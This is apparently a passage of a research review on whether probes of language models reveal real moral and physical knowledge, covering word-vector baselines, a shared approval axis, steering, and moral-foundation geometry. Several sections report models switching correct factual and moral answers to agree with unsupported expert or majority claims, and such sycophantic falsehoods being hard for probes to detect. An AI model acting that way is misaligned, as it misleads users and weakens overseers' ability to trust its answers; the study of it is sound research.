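A high R² on world places requires very little geographic knowledge. Barenholtz calculated the score of a hypothetical predictor that is given each place's country and always predicts the average position of that country's places. It would get 0.96 for latitude and 0.97 for longitude, better than any language model in the study. For historical figures, knowing the century is enough for an R² that rounds to 1.00. Gurnee and Tegmark therefore had good reason to worry that a model might encode only the country.

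Barenholtz subtracted each country's average position from both the predicted and true positions, then correlated the remainders to test whether the predictions captured more than the country. Perfect predictions would give a correlation of 1.

| What the probe reads | Within countries, latitude / longitude | Within centuries, year of death |
|---|---|---|
| GloVe, average of the name's words | 0.06 / 0.05 | 0.05 |
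| Pythia-2.8B | 0.20 / 0.12 | 0.10 |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.35 / 0.23 | 0.12 |

Llama-2 does better than the word vectors here, but it locates places only roughly and barely orders people within a century. Most of its advantage in R² comes from putting places in the right country and people in the right century. One would expect richer word associations to sharpen these distinctions, since places in one country share a language, a currency and institutions, and people of one century share events and vocabulary. Predicting locations and dates for entire held-out continents or periods was even harder, and no method did well.

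In a supporting analysis, Barenholtz removed from Llama-2's activations everything that a linear map could predict from the country, then trained a new probe on the remainder. Correlations within countries rose to 0.55 for latitude and 0.53 for longitude. The original probe had probably captured little about local position because nearly all the error it could reduce was between countries. When Barenholtz also removed what static word vectors could predict, the correlations fell only to 0.46 and 0.39. So Llama-2 seems to encode more local geography than the usual probe shows, and averaged word vectors explain only some of it.

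### Pain and emotion

Barenholtz repeated the test for two studies of inner states. Tagliabue, Dung and Berg had found a "pain direction" in 25 open models, using sentences such as "The knife slices into my finger. I feel:" and matched controls. Averaged word vectors separated the painful sentences from the controls with an AUC of 0.85 to 0.88, compared with 0.91 to 1.00 for the models. The word vectors were much worse at telling pain from intense pleasure (0.66 to 0.71), which the directions in all 25 models could do.

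Sofroniew and colleagues studied emotions in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 using stories whose writer was forbidden to name the emotion. Those stories are not public, so Barenholtz used 709 that another researcher had generated from the same instructions. With word vectors, Barenholtz identified the right emotion out of twelve for 41 to 51 per cent of the held-out stories, whereas always guessing the most common emotion would be right for 11 per cent. Accuracy was still 28 to 33 per cent with directions built from only the vectors for the emotions' names.

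The emotion result points to a risk for moral datasets, because banning a word doesn't remove the vocabulary that goes with it. Words such as "police", "sobbed" and "apologised" may still reveal the labels of stories that never use "wrong" or "immoral".

Barenholtz did not test moral judgment. "Moral injury" was one of five kinds of pain in the sentences, but the scores combine all five. Evidence on whether the argument applies to morality has to come from other studies, and none of them made quite the same comparison.

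### Size, danger and wrongness

Static vectors contain some knowledge of everyday objects as well as of cities. Grand, Blank and colleagues (2022), in *Semantic projection recovers rich human knowledge of multiple object features*, drew a line for size through GloVe's space by subtracting the vectors for "small", "little" and "tiny" from those for "large", "big" and "huge" and averaging the nine differences. An animal's predicted size is the dot product of its vector with that line:

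size(horse) = horse · (large − small, averaged over the nine pairs)

They built similar lines for danger, weight, temperature and other features, and compared the results with human ratings for 52 combinations of a category and a feature. The median correlation was 0.47, with results ranging from −0.15 for cities by cost to 0.94 for first names by gender. They built the lines without human ratings, so a probe fitted to those ratings might well do better.

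Grand and colleagues could recover danger from word vectors in every category they paired with it, but size only in some, such as animals and mythological creatures. *Context Matters* (2019) suggests this may be because judgments of size depend on what people are comparing. An ant is small among animals but enormous next to an atom, and the word "ant" has a single vector for both comparisons. Danger may also matter more to writers than size does, so the surrounding words may reflect it more clearly.

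In the closest available test, Schramowski and colleagues found that averaged GloVe vectors correlated only weakly (by their definition, below 0.4) with the same human answers that BERT's moral direction had matched at 0.78. One might expect static vectors to do better than this, since wrongness resembles danger more than it resembles size. A more recent sentence encoder did better than GloVe but worse than BERT.

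This is evidence against the sceptic, at least for moral verdicts, but the comparison is uneven. The GloVe scores appear to come from an older method that compares a question such as "Should I lie?" with a "yes" answer and a "no" answer, so some of the gap may be due to the method. Many of the test phrases were also chosen because context changes the verdict, as with killing time and killing people, and averaging word vectors blurs that difference. Barenholtz's probes, by contrast, learned from tens of thousands of labelled names. Fitting the same kind of probe to moral ratings of several thousand phrases, using GloVe and then a language model, would resolve much of this uncertainty.

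### How far word counts go on moral sentences

For moral relevance, the evidence favours the sceptic. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves*, followed a small open model, OLMo-2 1B, through the early part of its training. The developers had saved 37 copies of the model, one for every 1,000 training steps up to step 36,000. Reblitz-Richardson trained the same kind of linear probe on each copy for four sets of minimal pairs:

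- *Standard moral*: "She betrayed the woman" / "She greeted the woman"
- *Sentiment*: a sentence with "excellent food" / the same sentence with "terrible food"
- *Compositional moral*: "She lied to her parents to protect her younger brother" / the same sentence with "humiliate"
- *Syntax*: "She handed the finished report" / "She handed finished the report"

Each set also had a lexical baseline, the accuracy of a classifier that uses only which words a sentence contains. In the table below, a concept "emerges" at the first saved copy of the model in which the probe's accuracy, averaged over the model's 16 layers, reaches 0.70.

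| Set of pairs | Word counts alone | Emerges at step | Probe accuracy at that step | Accuracy at step 36,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard moral | 0.86 | 1,000 | 0.76 | 0.96 |
| Sentiment | 0.80 | 2,000 | 0.79 | 0.98 |
| Compositional moral | 0.63 | 5,000 | 0.71 | 0.77 |
| Syntax | 0.59 | 6,000 | 0.72 | 0.77 |

Word counts alone are enough to classify 86 per cent of the standard moral sentences correctly. Most of the model's final score of 96 per cent can therefore be achieved with a list of words like "betrayed", and reporting only that score would give the impression that the model had learned a lot about morality. The four concepts also emerge in order of how easily words alone can separate them. Reblitz-Richardson is sceptical about the standard pairs, concluding that their early emergence shows how quickly moral vocabulary becomes separable from neutral vocabulary.

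The moral probe crossed 0.70 at step 1,000 and the sentiment probe at step 2,000. At those steps, the moral probe was less accurate than word counts and the sentiment probe was about as accurate, so neither result was yet evidence of anything beyond word associations. The compositional and syntax probes were already more accurate than their baselines when they crossed 0.70.

The ordering is weaker evidence than it looks. With only four sets, two unrelated rankings would agree completely one time in 24. The order of the last two is also uncertain, because the compositional probe crossed the threshold anywhere between step 4,000 and step 7,000, depending on how the pairs were split into training and test sets. Separate probes for the six moral foundations all reached 100 per cent by step 3,000, but each was tested on just 16 examples, too few to show which foundation came first. A model that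 was acquiring real moral knowledge would presumably also start with the easy cases, where the wording makes the answer obvious.

The two moral sets are also hard to compare because the standard pairs contrast a wrong with a neutral act, which tests moral relevance, while the compositional pairs mostly test the verdict. The fall from 0.86 to 0.63 may therefore reflect the change from one strongly moral word to a combination of mild ones, the change from relevance to verdict, or both. On the compositional pairs, the fully trained model does much better than word counts, even on sentence types the probe has not seen.

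Word counts are also a weak control. A word-count classifier trained on "betrayed" cannot generalize to "deceived" unless that word was also in its training pairs, whereas static word vectors place the two close together. On the pain sentences, the best count of surface features reached 0.73 and averaged word vectors reached 0.85 to 0.88. If static vectors improved on word counts by a similar amount on the standard moral pairs, they would come very close to the model's 96 per cent. This is a guess, but it would be easy to check.

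Physical datasets need the same scrutiny. Tehenan and colleagues' spatial sentences name the relation outright, so a word list would presumably identify it almost perfectly. If the sceptic is right about both domains, moral and physical probes should beat equally strong baselines by similar, small margins. Nobody appears to have measured those margins for both kinds of knowledge in one model.

### Replies to the sceptic

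Defenders of richer representations can first point out that Llama-2's typical error on places is less than a third of the static entity vectors', and that it orders places within countries better. Combining the pieces of a name explains only part of Llama-2's accuracy, and the rest comes from how its layers process the name. When Barenholtz averaged Llama-2's own input vectors over all the pieces, before any layer had processed them, the scores fell to about the level of ordinary word vectors (0.52 to 0.60).

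A sceptic can answer that the layers supply better word associations, ones that take account of context. Barenholtz allows for both this possibility and the opposite one, and says that the comparison cannot fully separate them. But everything a language model learns from text comes from patterns in how words occur, so if any pattern counts as an association, no result could count against the view. The view has definite content only if "association" means something like a fixed vector per word, and that version is false for a good part of what Llama-2 encodes about places.

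The entity vectors are open to a different objection, because they start with information that the language model has to work out. Llama-2 receives only the letters of a name and must infer which Washington is meant, whereas Wikipedia2Vec is given the right article. Wikipedia2Vec also learned from Wikipedia, the source of the place names. Barenholtz accepts this and treats the result as an existence proof that fixed associations are enough for most of the probe's score once somebody has identified the place or person. Moral knowledge has no obvious equivalent. A vector for the whole act of lying to protect a brother would already contain much of the interpretation that the model is supposed to supply.

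Researchers also disagree about what the static results mean. Barenholtz uses them to challenge claims about world models, while Grand and colleagues take very similar results as a sign of how much people could learn about the world from language alone. The mathematics of Karkada and colleagues fits either reading, since it traces the map in word vectors to the way distances in the world affect which words appear together. Finding latitude in GloVe shows that a model needs no elaborate machinery to acquire it, so a probe's success is poor evidence that such machinery exists. The finding doesn't show that the latitude itself is spurious.

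More decisive tests would use descriptions whose wording points to one answer and whose facts support another. Barenholtz suggests using items whose described location or date differs from what their names imply. Lepori and colleagues' sentences about the microscope and the traveller come close to this for physical commonsense. A moral version would describe a kind act in words associated with crime, such as a locksmith who breaks into a burning house to rescue a child, and a cruel act in words associated with affection.

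None of these comparisons tests what happens when researchers change a model's activations, as Gurnee and Tegmark did with a single neuron and Yu and colleagues did by steering. A static embedding can match a probe's score, but it produces no answers that researchers could alter, so it cannot reproduce or explain away the effects of these changes.

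## The view that moral judgment runs on a general scale of approval

A third view, unlike the sceptic's, treats moral and physical knowledge differently. On this view, a language model judges an act by placing it on a general scale of approval, which it also uses for liking and agreement. The model may use the same scale to accept or reject claims about the physical world, but for those it also has relevant stored facts, such as the weight of a bowling ball. Moral judgments have no such external standard, so anything that shifts the model's general approval should shift its moral judgments too.

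Nobody seems to defend this whole view. Its two halves come from separate studies, one on a common axis for values and facts and the other on how factual and moral answers hold up under social pressure. Liga and colleagues point out that psychologists have a similar dispute about people. Some treat moral judgment as a separate domain, and others treat it as one use of a general capacity to evaluate conduct.

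Some evidence linking morality to liking comes from outside the models' activations. Xie and colleagues used static word embeddings to predict how morally positive nearly 14,000 English nouns are, and the predictions correlated with people's ratings of how pleasant the words are. *Do Emotions Influence Moral Judgment in Large Language Models?* (2026) reports that adding positive emotion to a situation generally raises models' ratings of its moral acceptability, and adding negative emotion generally lowers them. In Qwen-3-8B, the average shifts were +1.21 and −1.15 on a seven-point scale. These shifts may be partly reasonable, since distress can be a sign of harm.

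### One axis for values, words and the alphabet

The main evidence for a common scale inside a language model comes from Lu, Song and Wang (2025), in *A Unified Representation Underlying the Judgment of Large Language Models*. They gave Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, an open model from Alibaba, 175 value statements such as "Abortion should be a legal option." The model either chose between A (support) and B (oppose) or rated its support from 0 to 9. At each layer, they took the activations just before the answer and computed their first principal component, as Schramowski and colleagues had done to find BERT's moral direction. They used 134 statements for this step, split roughly evenly between those the model supported and those it opposed.

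At layer 28 of 48, this "judgment axis" explained 26.3 per cent of the variance. A statement's position on the axis had a correlation of 0.892 with the model's decision, while no other component had a correlation above 0.3.

Lu and colleagues then derived two more axes in the same way. One came from the model's judgments of whether single words such as "gain" and "loss" were positive or negative (their valence), and the other from its judgments of whether claims such as "'a' comes before 'b'" were right or wrong. They scored the activations from each task along both that task's own axis and the judgment axis. The two sets of scores correlated at 0.964 for word valence, 0.995 for the alphabet and 0.988 for sums such as 1 + 2 = 4. They named the common dimension the valence-assent axis because it seems to combine what is good with what is true.

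The design helps make this axis prominent, because activations read just before a balanced set of answers will probably differ mainly by which answer comes next. The materials also differ somewhat from this report's two domains. Most of the value statements concern public policy rather than personal wrongdoing, and none of the tasks tests knowledge of physical objects.

### Similar scores, different directions

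Correlations as high as 0.964 and 0.995 are easy to get when the points fall into two clusters. Suppose an item's score on each axis is +1 for "yes" items or −1 for "no" items, plus random variation with standard deviation *s* that is independent on the two axes. With equal numbers of both, the correlation is

r = 1 / (1 + s²)

With *s* at 0.2, r is 0.96, even though the two scores are unrelated within each cluster. An r of 0.995 requires an *s* of about 0.07. The reported correlations therefore show that the axes sort items into the same two groups, but not that they agree on degree, for example on whether murder is worse than shoplifting.

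Lu and colleagues also compared the axes themselves and found much lower agreement. The correlation between the axes' entries was 0.556 for judgment and valence and 0.640 for judgment and alphabet. These correlations behave much like cosines, so the judgment axis is roughly 56 degrees from the valence axis and 50 degrees from the alphabet axis. Unrelated directions would be close to 90 degrees apart, so the judgment axis partly overlaps with each of the other two.

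Which figure matters depends on the question. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, compared probes for truth in different domains and found that the ordinary cosine was often near zero even when a probe trained on one domain worked well on another. They replaced it with

cos_Σ(a, b) = aᵀΣb / √(aᵀΣa · bᵀΣb)

where a and b are the two directions and Σ is the covariance of the activations on the test texts. This is simply the correlation between the scores that the two directions give those texts, which is the kind of figure Lu and colleagues put first. It predicted how well probes transferred with an R² of 0.98, against 0.56 for the ordinary cosine. A high score correlation is thus good evidence that one axis can do the other's sorting, and poor evidence that the model has only one axis.

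Ying and colleagues found both shared and separate directions for truth in Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, which is more complicated than a single scale. They used definitional, empirical, logical, fictional and ethical statements, with the ethical ones adapted from the ETHICS benchmark. A probe trained on any one kind worked well on the others. But after they removed the directions that several domains had in common, they could still find directions that identified true statements in one domain and were close to chance in the rest.

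### Approval, agreement or just "yes"

The valence-assent axis can't be tied to one particular pair of answer words, since steering along it also changed ratings from 0 to 9 and judgments of news headlines, for which the options were M (positive) and N (negative). This is evidence against the simpler explanation that the axis only encodes whether the model is about to answer "yes" or "no".

Lu and colleagues also had the model choose between two words without asking it a question. Eighty pairs contained a good word and a bad one, such as "kind" and "cruel", and 20 were neutral, such as "banana" and "apple". Steering strongly shifted the choice in the first group (slope 0.795) but had no significant effect in the second (slope 0.03, 95 per cent interval −0.017 to 0.080). This makes it unlikely that steering merely disturbs the model or favours whichever option comes first.

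The null result is weaker evidence against a yes-or-no direction. Neither "banana" nor "apple" means yes, so a pure "yes" direction wouldn't affect that pair either. The other group includes "true" and "false", "correct" and "incorrect", and "support" and "oppose", which are close to yes and no. The order of subtraction within each neutral pair is also arbitrary, so opposite effects on different pairs could cancel in the average. Separate results for pairs such as "joyful" and "angry", which don't express agreement, would be more informative. Lu and colleagues included such pairs, but the slope they report pools them with the rest.

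The ethical statements in Ying and colleagues' data help to separate agreement from approval. In each one, an assistant calls an act "wrong" or "not wrong", and the statement counts as true if it matches the benchmark's label. "This is wrong", said of a theft, is a true statement that expresses disapproval, so a probe for approval of the act should score it low, and a probe for agreement with the statement should score it high. Probes trained on plain facts carried over to these statements, so moral and factual verdicts in this test seem to share something more like agreement than approval.

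Liga and colleagues provide the better test of approval itself. They wrote pairs of phrases that differ in a moral standard, in another standard such as prudence or manners, or in how good a thing is, and five annotators checked the categories. They then copied the output of single attention heads, the components that bring in information from earlier words, from one phrase of a pair to the other, and measured how much the model's answer changed. In each of 14 models, ten heads chosen using moral examples accounted for the same share of the total effect for moral pairs as for pairs that differ in another standard. The ratio of the two shares was 1.00 when the prompt contained the word "morally" and 0.90 when it did not.

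These heads mattered less for phrases about things. But when the prompt left out "morally", they mattered as much for phrases about something good or bad happening to a person as for judgments of conduct. In all 14 models, adding a single direction to the activations shifted moral, other normative and descriptive judgments alike. So the scale seems to be a broad one of good and bad, and moral approval is one use of it. Half of the models were base models, so the pattern doesn't depend on instruction tuning. Lu and colleagues had left open whether it did.

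The models do distinguish which standard applies. When Liga and colleagues asked what a phrase was "a matter of", the models preferred the annotators' category 81 to 92 per cent of the time. But removing the direction for the moral category, or swapping it for another category's, weakened moral verdicts by only 2 to 11 per cent in seven of the eight models they tested this way. On this evidence, the models' moral verdicts are mostly general evaluation, with a small, specifically moral contribution.

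### Where the axis and the facts disagree

If the model also uses the valence-assent axis to answer factual questions, supporters of the view need another reason to think that facts are different. Lu and colleagues' results for the alphabet task may provide one. The researchers used AUC (0.5 is chance) to compare how well positions on the axis predicted the model's own answers and the correct ones.

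| Model (instruction-tuned) | Model's accuracy (%) | AUC for the model's answers | AUC for the truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 51 | 1.000 | 0.706 |
| Mistral-7B | 51 | 1.000 | 0.887 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 69 | 0.999 | 0.719 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 92 | 1.000 | 0.990 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 78 | 0.938 | 0.999 |

In the weaker models, the axis follows the model's answer rather than the truth, which is why Lu and colleagues speak of assent. In the largest model, it follows the truth. That model got 22 per cent of the items wrong, yet its positions on the axis separated true claims from false ones almost perfectly. Nobody could fill in the last column for "Abortion should be a legal option" without first settling the moral question, and the view relies on this asymmetry.

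Steering along the axis can push a model away from a known fact. Lu and colleagues asked models to reason in writing before answering, and steered them towards the true or the false answer. Steering towards the false answer lowered accuracy and produced more arguments that were coherent but rested on a false premise. Asked whether toads are frogs, the model stressed the differences between them when steered towards "no" and their shared classification when steered towards "yes".

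On one item, steering changed a model's verdict but apparently not its stored knowledge of letter order. Unsteered, Qwen2.5-14B correctly rejected the claim that "ice" comes before "house" in the alphabet. With enough steering it accepted the claim, although it still wrote that *h* comes before *i*. In Qwen2.5-32B, strong steering changed the stated fact as well, and the model wrote that *i* comes before *h*. These results come from a single item, so they don't show which pattern is typical.

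Lu and colleagues found a similar axis in all eight models they tested, which had 3 to 72 billion parameters. Steering along it changed value judgments and headline judgments in each model, and made coherent but false arguments more common on questions of fact. They could study the alphabetical ordering of words in only four models, because the other four were too inaccurate at it before steering.

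Lu and colleagues predict that the axis matters little when there is no claim to accept or reject, as in "3 + 8 = ?", but they did not test this. A test for physical commonsense could compare "What does a bowling ball weigh?" with "A bowling ball weighs six kilograms. Right or wrong?" If steering along the axis changed only the second answer, the model's knowledge of weight would be separate from the scale. If the view is right, moral knowledge would be much harder to separate in this way.

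### Facts and morals under social pressure

In *Right or Wrong, Models Comply*, Kim and Flanigan (2026) made a more direct comparison by applying the same social pressure to factual and moral answers. They took 1,000 factual questions from two standard benchmarks and 2,000 moral ones from ETHICS, and gave each question two options, A and B. After recording a model's first answer, they asked again with a note saying, without giving reasons, that experts or most respondents favoured one option.

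They measured two rates. The beneficial rate is how often a model with a wrong first answer switched when the note favoured the right one. The harmful rate is how often a model with a right first answer switched when the note favoured the wrong one. The ratio

A = beneficial rate / harmful rate

is above 1 if a model gives way more readily to good advice than to bad.

| | Factual questions | Moral questions |
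|---|---|---|
| Accuracy before pressure | 69.1% | 50.3% |
| Beneficial rate | 40.2% | 36.8% |
| Harmful rate | 31.8% | 37.1% |
| Average A over nine models | 1.58 | 1.04 |

On factual questions, A was higher for more accurate models and reached 3.26 for GPT-4o. On moral questions, it stayed between 0.92 and 1.17 for every model. Asking models to reason briefly first raised both moral rates to about 51 per cent, and telling them not to conform cut both to about 17 per cent. Neither instruction significantly changed the moral ratio. Kim and Flanigan suggest that models can compare pressure with a stable reference for facts but not for morals, perhaps because they learned morality from human opinion.

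The factual result is less uniform than it looks from the average. The median ratio was 1.32, and three of the nine models had ratios below 1, so they followed bad advice slightly more often than good. The difference between the factual and moral ratios was barely significant in a one-sided test (p = 0.049).

### A moral baseline at chance

The bigger problem is that the model's moral accuracy was about chance, at 50.3 per cent, before any pressure. Both kinds of note push against the model's first answer. If the labels are unrelated to the model's answers, they only divide identical situations into two groups, one called beneficial and the other harmful. The model would then switch equally often in both groups, and A would be close to 1 however well it judged morality.

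Kim and Flanigan tried to exclude ambiguous questions by keeping only those on which at least seven of the nine models gave the same first answer. The moral ratio was still near 1, at 0.94. But on these questions the shared answer matched the moral label only about 51 per cent of the time, against 78 per cent for the factual questions. Since the models largely agreed with one another but matched the moral labels only about half the time, the problem most likely lies in the labels or in the way the researchers turned the items into A/B questions.

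Published scores on ETHICS are consistent with this. In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models* (Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei, 2026), the base version of Llama-3.1-8B scored 65 per cent on commonsense morality and about 58 per cent on duties and justice. Instruction-tuned models generally did better. Alizadeh and colleagues also had base models label the items by searching for a set of labels that predicted one another well. With this method, which uses no human labels, Llama-3.1-70B reached 94 per cent on duties and justice. In Kim and Flanigan's test, the 70B model scored 49.4 per cent.

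GPT-4o scored 48.6 per cent on Kim and Flanigan's moral questions, but 94.3 per cent on the commonsense part of *JETHICS* (2025), a Japanese dataset modelled on ETHICS. Commonsense items made up a quarter of Kim and Flanigan's questions. If GPT-4o had also scored 94.3 per cent on those, it must have averaged about 33 per cent on the rest, which is far below chance.

Other studies also report chance scores, which can be a product of the test. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) reports accuracies of 49.7 per cent for duties, 50.1 per cent for justice, 70.8 per cent for commonsense morality and 86.8 per cent for virtues. The two chance scores did not change at all when the researchers varied how strongly they steered the model, as would happen if it gave one fixed answer to every item. The average over the four parts is still 64 per cent, well above Kim and Flanigan's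 figure.

The moral ratio of 1.04 is therefore very weak evidence about moral judgment. A comparison of confident answers is somewhat better evidence, because it depends less on the labels. In the seven models for which Kim and Flanigan had data, misleading pressure changed answers with a probability above 0.9 on 41 per cent of moral questions and 19 per cent of factual ones. But if the A/B format confused the models, some of that confidence may have been a preference for a letter. A fairer test would use only moral items on which a model's answer matches the label whichever option comes first, and pair them with equally easy questions about physical objects.

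The models in this study and in Lu and colleagues' are also old, dating from 2024 and 2025, and the best current systems are far more capable. The factual ratio rose with accuracy, so newer models may resist bad factual advice better. It is unknown whether they also resist bad moral advice better, because the chance baseline would have hidden any improvement.

### How firmly facts are anchored

The view also assumes that a model's factual verdicts are more stable than its moral ones, but there is some evidence against this. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) fitted one direction for factual answers and another for ethical answers in Gemma 3 27B, using yes-or-no questions with no preceding text. They then told the model it was "opposite day" and gave it two examples of reversed answers. Both directions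 flipped, so that unethical answers scored as ethical and false ones scored as factual, even though factual answers have an external standard.

These directions may have tracked which answer was appropriate in the context. Lampinen and colleagues therefore fitted a new factual direction that also worked on opposite day, and followed it through longer conversations. In one script, the model claimed to be conscious, and in another it claimed to be a god. The new direction stayed reliable for basic science but flipped for questions about the conversation's topic. When a script had two models argue about whether they were conscious, the direction flipped with each change of speaker. Science-fiction stories had much less effect, which suggests that the role the model is playing matters more than the content alone.

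Much smaller changes in context can also move such a direction. *Truth-value judgment in language models* (Schouten, Bloem and colleagues, 2024) tested probes for truth on school science questions in Llama-2-7B. One probe's average probability that an answer was correct rose from 0.50 to 0.78 after supporting sentences and fell to 0.24 after contradicting ones, as it should if the model takes evidence into account. But replacing the supporting sentences with random characters moved the probe by about as much on average. Training the probe on examples with preceding sentences roughly halved this error.

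Falsehoods produced under social pressure are particularly hard for probes to detect. Ying and colleagues collected cases in which a model abandoned its own answer to a science question to agree with a user who claimed expertise. Probes trained on ordinary facts could barely tell these answers from honest ones (AUC of about 0.55). The probes did better on base models (for the 70B Llama model, 0.74 before later training and 0.62 after), so later training seems to have made this kind of falsehood harder to detect. A probe trained on all the domains together did detect it, so the models still encoded the difference.

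In the long conversations, well-established science held steady along the factual direction, while claims that depended on the role shifted. So the contrast between facts and morals can't be that factual directions are fixed and moral ones move. Lampinen and colleagues did not track the ethical direction through those conversations. If verdicts on murder and theft held as steady as basic science, widespread agreement in the training text could be keeping moral judgments stable in the way that, on this view, only an external standard can keep factual ones stable.

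## The geometry of moral and physical concepts

In *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge*, Reblitz-Richardson describes three patterns in the directions that probes find for moral concepts such as harm, cheating and betrayal. In collapse, the directions are nearly the same and their mean cosine similarity is close to 1, as would happen if the model had only one scale of approval and no other moral concepts. In isolation, the directions lie at right angles and the mean is close to 0, as would happen if the model encoded each moral concern separately. In integration, the directions differ but overlap, and the mean is somewhere in between.

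### Six moral directions

Reblitz-Richardson tested three open models from the research institute Ai2: OLMo-2 1B, the larger OLMo-2 7B, and OLMoE-1B-7B, which sends each piece of text through a few of its many sub-networks. Each of the six moral foundations had 40 minimal pairs of a moral and a neutral sentence, which another language model wrote from handmade examples. A separate linear probe for each foundation learned from 32 of these pairs, using activations averaged over the whole sentence. That left only eight pairs for testing, so the probes' accuracies say little, but their directions are more informative. These are the directions' cosines at layer 7 of OLMo-2 1B:

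| | Fairness | Liberty | Loyalty | Authority | Sanctity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Care | 0.26 | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.23 |
| Fairness | | 0.24 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| Liberty | | | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.25 |
| Loyalty | | | | 0.33 | 0.24 |
| Authority | | | | | 0.30 |

The mean cosine is 0.26, an angle of about 75 degrees. Across layers, it ranges from 0.19 to 0.24 in the 7B model and from 0.22 to 0.29 in OLMoE, so all three models show integration. If the overlap comes from one common axis and the directions are otherwise unrelated, about 26 per cent of each direction's squared length lies along that axis and the other 74 per cent is specific to the foundation.

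Reblitz-Richardson tested whether any six concepts would overlap this much by building six non-moral probes in the same way, for sentiment, formality, grammaticality, tense, number (singular or plural) and topic. In one version, each non-moral sentence had its own neutral counterpart, as the moral sentences did. In another, all six concepts shared one set of 40 neutral sentences. Both versions used only OLMo-2 1B.

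| Six concepts | Neutral sentences | Mean cosine | First component, from the formula below | First component, observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-moral | matched to each concept | 0.013 | 0.178 | 0.183 |
| Moral foundations | matched to each concept | 0.26 | 0.383 | 0.388 |
| Non-moral | one set for all | 0.53 | 0.608 | 0.612 |

The figure of 0.53 may partly reflect the method. Subtracting the same neutral average *n* from six different averages leaves −*n* in every direction. If *n* and the six averages are unrelated and equally long, any two of the directions have a cosine of 0.5, even though the concepts have nothing in common. The moral probes avoid this problem because each foundation has its own neutral sentences. Yu and colleagues contrasted all five of their foundations with one set of social norms, so we should expect some overlap among those directions for this reason alone.

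The last two columns of the table give the share of variance along the first principal component, the axis that the six directions have most in common. For *k* directions of length one that all have cosine *c* with one another, this share is

[1 + (k − 1)c] / k

With k = 6 and c = 0.26, the value is (1 + 5 × 0.26) / 6, or 0.383. Six unrelated directions would give 1/6, or about 0.167. Reblitz-Richardson rightly points out that the observed 0.388 is just the mean cosine in another form, not additional evidence.

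Another of the study's measures, a count of components, does not rule out collapse. Reblitz-Richardson subtracts the average direction, finds that five components are needed to explain 90 per cent of the variance at every layer, and concludes that the directions have not collapsed. But the count would also be five if the six directions all had a cosine of 0.95 with one another, because subtracting their average would remove the common part and leave five equal components. Random directions give five as well. The case against collapse therefore rests on the cosines.

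The true overlap may be larger than 0.26. Each probe fits 2,049 numbers to 64 sentences, so its direction partly reflects which sentences were in the training set. When Reblitz-Richardson redrew the training pairs at random, the new directions had an average cosine of a little over 0.8 with the originals in the middle and later layers. Such random error pulls cosines between concepts towards zero. If each fitted direction had a cosine of 0.8 with the direction that unlimited data would give, and the errors were independent, a true cosine of 0.41 would be measured as 0.26. The result also depends on the method used to find the directions. At the first layer, differences of means gave an average cosine of 0.41, compared with 0.22 for probe weights. The non-moral figure, 0.013, would stay near zero after any plausible correction for such errors.

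The overlap appears early in training. In OLMo-2 1B, the mean cosine rose from 0.06 before training to 0.34 at step 5,000, then fell slowly to 0.29 by step 36,000 while accuracy hardly changed. The model seems to first learn something common to moral sentences and then separate the different concerns.

### What the moral directions share

The part common to the moral directions may be emotion rather than morality, since sentences about cruelty and betrayal are more upsetting than their neutral counterparts. Sentiment was one of the non-moral concepts, but a single emotional concept can't create an axis that all six share. Reblitz-Richardson identifies the missing control, a set of emotional but non-moral concepts with matched neutral sentences, but did not run it. The emotional sentences could describe bereavement, illness, storm damage or the return of a lost dog. If the directions for these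 concepts overlapped as much as the moral ones and shared the same axis, emotional charge would explain the result.

The control concepts also have much less in common than the moral foundations do. Tense has little to do with topic or formality, so it would be surprising if their directions overlapped, whereas care, loyalty and authority are all kinds of moral concern. The directions for six kinds of weather or six kinds of tool might well have a mean cosine of 0.26 too. The comparison therefore shows that moral concepts overlap more than an assortment of linguistic ones, but not that they overlap more than physical concepts would.

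Directions for moral verdicts are arranged quite differently from directions for moral concerns. Liga and colleagues computed one verdict direction from moral pairs, such as comforting or mocking a crying child, and another from pairs about prudence, manners, taste and evidence. The cosine between the two was 0.72 to 0.94. Part of the gap between these figures and 0.26 must come from the method, since Liga and colleagues used differences of means, other models and the activation at the end of the prompt. Still, a model could plausibly use much the same direction for "good" and "bad" across many standards and encode the kind of standard in other directions.

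There is some direct evidence that distinct moral concepts can exist in the same model as the general scale of approval described in the previous section. Liga and colleagues studied eight small models. Partway through each network, they used a linear approximation of the remaining layers to estimate how likely the model was to produce words such as "morality" and "ethics". At the best layer, this estimate separated moral pairs from the other normative pairs with an AUC of 0.95 to 0.99, although the prompt didn't mention any standard.

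### The groups that moral theory predicts

The predicted groups are care, fairness and liberty in one, and loyalty, authority and sanctity in the other. In the table above, the average cosine is 0.265 between directions in the same group and 0.26 between directions in different groups, so there is practically no sign of the two groups at that layer.

Reblitz-Richardson's formal test could not have confirmed the grouping. It compares the theory's split with every other way of dividing six foundations into two sets of three. Only ten such divisions exist, so the p-value would be 0.10 even if the theory's split ranked first. In OLMo-2 1B, the p-values ranged from 0.40 to 0.80, so the theory's split never ranked higher than fourth. A later version of the theory divides fairness into equality and proportionality, which makes seven concerns when liberty is included. These can be divided into groups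 of four and three in 35 ways, so a repeat of the test could give a p-value as low as 0.03.

The foundations also departed from the predicted groups in the 14 models studied by Yu and colleagues, who measured how far apart the foundations' Reddit posts lay along directions that contrast one foundation with another. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the distance was 0.07 between loyalty and authority and 0.82 between sanctity and authority, although the theory groups all three together. The two studies' results partly agree. Loyalty and authority have the highest cosine in the table above, and fairness is closer to authority than to care. But sanctity was isolated in most of Yu and colleagues' models, whereas Reblitz-Richardson's clustering grouped it with care at 10 of 16 layers. Reblitz-Richardson suggests that care and sanctity both concern the protection of something vulnerable. That is a reasonable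 guess, but one could probably find a similar explanation for most pairs of foundations.

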